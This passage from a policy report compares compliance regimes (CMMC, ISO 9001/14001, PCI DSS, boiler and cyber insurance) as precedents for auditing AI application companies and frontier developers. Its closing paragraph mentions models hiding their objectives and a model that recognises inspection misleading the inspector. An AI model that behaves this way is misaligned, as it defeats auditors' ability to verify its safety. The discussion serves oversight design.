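Cost was the other reason. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimated that compliance could cost a small company $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. On these figures, removing the outside check would leave about two-thirds of the cost, much of it probably for security that contractors should have had for years. Some of the cost blamed on the outside check therefore came from the standard itself, though the extra $205,200 for the check is still a lot for a small manufacturer.

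In September a further order required contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Self-assessments and selected government checks still apply, according to the DoD CIO website. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since set out steps for reform.

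The prospect of an outside check may already have had an effect. In a survey of 302 defence contractors published by the compliance company CyberSheath, the average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Companies preparing for an assessor may have looked harder at their own systems and found problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* connects the doubts with the suspension, but this is less likely because the survey took place in May, two months earlier.

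In other results reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. More than a third therefore failed the first time, although nearly all had hired an adviser to prepare them. Companies that volunteered early were probably better prepared than the rest, so this is decent evidence that outside assessors catch faults that self-assessments miss.

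The programme also spread further down the supply chain than the department intended. CSIS reports that large contractors imposed the stricter level on small subcontractors that handled no sensitive information, in case they handled some later. This shows that a flow-down can work when the company passing on the duty is the stronger party. But even the Pentagon would not exclude thousands of suppliers that it needed, so q in the earlier formula was low.

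### ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, are the standards most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. All three are management-system standards, and independent bodies certify organizations against them.

Customers did much to spread ISO 9001. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results fit a pattern in which exporters certified to satisfy foreign customers, especially in Europe, and then asked their own suppliers to do the same. The survey relied on firms' memory of why and when they certified, so it is weaker evidence than purchase records would be. Still, ISO 9001 is the best precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 becoming common through customer pressure.

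It is less clear whether certified companies improved. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Ann Terlaak and Andrew King, 2006) followed American factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. These findings are consistent with the certificate working mainly as a signal that won business for factories that were already good, or appeared to be.

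*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes some of the difference between ambitious companies and the rest, but it cannot account for factors missing from the records, such as a new manager who wanted both growth and certification.

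The results for ISO 14001 are more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classed as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance. The standard may have caused this difference, but all of these facilities also faced a regulator that could punish them, so the study provides little evidence of what certification achieves where there is no law.

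Compliance also depends on how closely customers monitor it. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates and found that the firms chose how thoroughly to follow the standard. They followed it more thoroughly when customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses. An official or a bank that only checks that a certificate exists should therefore expect weaker compliance.

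### The payment-card standard

Any shop that accepts credit cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a private set of rules for protecting card data. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard usually have no contract with the shop, so they impose the standard on the bank that processes its payments, and the bank passes the requirement on to the shop. If the shop fails to comply, the network can fine the bank, which normally recovers the money from the shop. A shop that keeps refusing to comply could lose the ability to take cards.

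Visa's campaign in the United States comes closest to a before-and-after test. At the end of 2006, Visa said it would fine banks up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved compliance by set dates in 2007, and it offered $20 million in rewards. By Visa's count, compliance among the largest merchants rose from roughly one in eight in 2006 to more than three-quarters by the end of 2007. The retailer TJX disclosed in January 2007 that tens of millions of card numbers had been stolen, which must have frightened some merchants into action too. But fear alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise just as the fines took effect.

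Getting companies to pass an assessment proved easier than keeping them compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that 55.4% of organisations met every requirement at an interim check in 2016, but only 27.9% did in 2019. Its clients changed from year to year, which may explain part of the fall. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013 and lost the details of about 40 million cards to hackers within three months.

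Verizon has also reported that none of the breached companies it investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it appears, because investigators who arrive after a theft look for faults until they find one. Most companies also failed at least one requirement by 2019, so most victims would have done so even if the requirements did nothing to stop thieves.

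### Boilers, fire and cyber insurance

In the nineteenth century, some insurers paid for inspections or tests of equipment that could cause the losses they covered. Steam boilers exploded often, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance that included regular inspections by its own engineers, who could tell the owner to repair a boiler or lose cover. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in 1894 with money from fire insurers.

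The evidence that this made people safer is historical. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but metallurgy and design also improved, and there is no good control group. The best-known successes of insurance also ended in legislation. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules, even though insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost 40 years. In its report on AI insurance, CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and that its model codes have no legal force until governments adopt them, which they almost always do.

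For most of the market's history, cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and rarely sent anyone to inspect policyholders' security. Researchers disagree about how well this worked. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* asserts that insurers' requirements improved protection for the whole industry, but gives no data. Trout summarises contrary evidence from insurance in general, including insurers that underpriced risk to win market share and policyholders that complied only superficially or hid information.

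CSIS credits underwriters' requirements with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but also says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature without developing a way to verify clients' security. Both can be true if insurers' questionnaires changed what companies bought but not how well they used it.

In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to its questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that reported hardening their systems, for example by switching off features they did not need, were five to six times less likely to have an incident. So insurers do ask about some of the right precautions. But the clients were reporting on themselves, and a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well, so the study cannot show that the questionnaire made anyone safer.

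Insurers usually discover a false answer on an application only after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a client, International Control Services, to cancel its policy after a ransomware attack, because the company had wrongly stated that it used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Such cases give other applicants a reason to be honest, but they don't reveal faults before a loss, as boiler inspections do.

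Three differences explain most of the contrast. Boiler insurers kept seeing the same few causes of failure, while cyber insurers faced attackers who changed their methods. An engineer could also test a boiler in a way that no questionnaire can test a network. Finally, boiler insurers were willing to refuse cover, whereas cyber insurers competed for clients on easy terms until ransomware losses jumped around 2020. Those losses led many cyber insurers to start turning away applicants without multifactor authentication.

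### Comparing the conditions

The table compares application companies and frontier developers with the older schemes. The AI entries are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| | Companies to check | How measurable compliance is | How often losses occur | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Tens of thousands | High, for a short list of settings | Often | Low: a few hundred pounds for the smallest companies, plus any repairs |
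| US defence cybersecurity | More than 100,000 | Fairly high, but each assessment takes time | Often, though victims may not notice | Up to about $594,000 for a small company |
| ISO 9001 | Around a million | Low for product quality, higher for procedures | Often, mostly as small defects | Moderate |
| Payment cards | Millions | High on the day, hard to sustain | Often, and fraud is easy to price | Low for a small shop, high for a large chain |
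| Boiler insurance | Thousands | High: an engineer can test the boiler | Often in the early decades | Moderate: repairs, with inspection in the premium |
| AI application companies | Thousands | Fair for routine tasks, poor for rare failures | Often, but companies seldom report them | Moderate for a certificate, more for regular testing |
| Frontier developers | A handful | Fair for ordinary use, poor for catastrophic risks | Almost never for catastrophes | Trivial for a certificate, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars for a delay |

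Like small defence contractors, application companies are numerous, depend on a few large customers and can't easily afford an audit. If every hospital and bank demanded an outside assessment next year, there would probably be too few assessors, as there were for the Pentagon. A cheap, narrow standard like Cyber Essentials would have a better chance of spreading. It could, for example, ban agents that combine all three abilities of the "lethal trifecta".

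Assessments of frontier developers would be easier to staff because there are so few of these companies. Ten full-time assessors at each of five developers would make 50 people, fewer than a tenth of the 633 certified assessors that the Pentagon's programme had by late 2025. Finding that many is clearly possible, and these companies can afford the fees.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes it harder for a buyer to threaten them. Visa could threaten merchants because there were millions of merchants and very few card networks. In AI, the frontier developers are in the card networks' position, so the precedent suggests that they could impose a standard on application companies, as Anthropic did with its data-retention rule, but not that application companies could impose one on frontier developers.

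The largest gap between AI and the earlier cases is in loss data. Every scheme in the table with convincing evidence of changed behaviour dealt with a harm frequent enough to count. Insurers could learn in the same way from the everyday mistakes of AI agents, and over a few years they may discover which precautions reduce claims, unless their new exclusions stop them from collecting the data. Catastrophes may produce no claims until it is too late, so insurers and customers would have to act on test results and expert judgment, which boiler insurers seldom had to do.

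### Products that change within months

A boiler changed little in the months after an inspection, apart from slight wear, but a certificate for an AI system can go out of date as soon as the developer releases a new version of the model. If Tarnbrook's developer releases a new version every two months, it will release 18 during a three-year certificate and six between one annual audit and the next.

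Cybersecurity has had a milder form of this problem. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants its CMMC programme to become more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The payment-card standard requires scans for weaknesses at least every three months, as often as AIUC-1 requires tests of agents. Cyber Essentials gives companies 14 days to install updates that fix serious flaws. A rule like this still applies after the product changes because it tells the company what to do when something changes.

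The analogy holds reasonably well for an application company. A standard could require Tarnbrook to test every new version of the model before patients use it, and to keep the results. On a yearly visit, an assessor could compare the test dates with the upgrade dates. This would be more demanding than most ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but no more unusual than checking whether a shop had done its quarterly scans.

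The boiler insurance precedent holds less well for a frontier developer, because a new model can have abilities that last year's tests did not cover. Somebody would have to rewrite the tests about as fast as models improve, while ISO usually takes years to revise a standard. Anthropic also warns that models can hide their objectives. If a model can tell when it is being inspected, it could mislead the inspector, a problem the Hartford's engineers never faced with boilers.
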